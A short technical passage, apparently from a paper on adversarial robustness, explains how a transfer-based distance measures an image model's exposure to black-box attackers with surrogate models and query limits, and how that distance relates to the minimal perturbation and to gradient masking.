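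A transferable distance measures how exposed a model is to an attacker with particular surrogates, a particular attack and a limited number of queries. That can be the right measure for a service that keeps its weights secret. In Ma and colleagues' tests with five surrogates, an attacker limited to 1,000 queries needed a perturbation on Swin about 15 times as large as the one needed by an attacker allowed 10,000. A defender could use such a comparison to decide whether to limit queries.

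The distance can shrink without any change to the defended model if a better surrogate appears or the weights leak. With the weights, an attacker can search for d* directly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that HORNET's transfer may suffer when the available source models are too few or too unlike the target, so a large distance may reflect a poor set of surrogates. The distance is an upper bound on d*, usually looser than the bound from a good white-box attack. If it is tighter, that is a sign of gradient masking.
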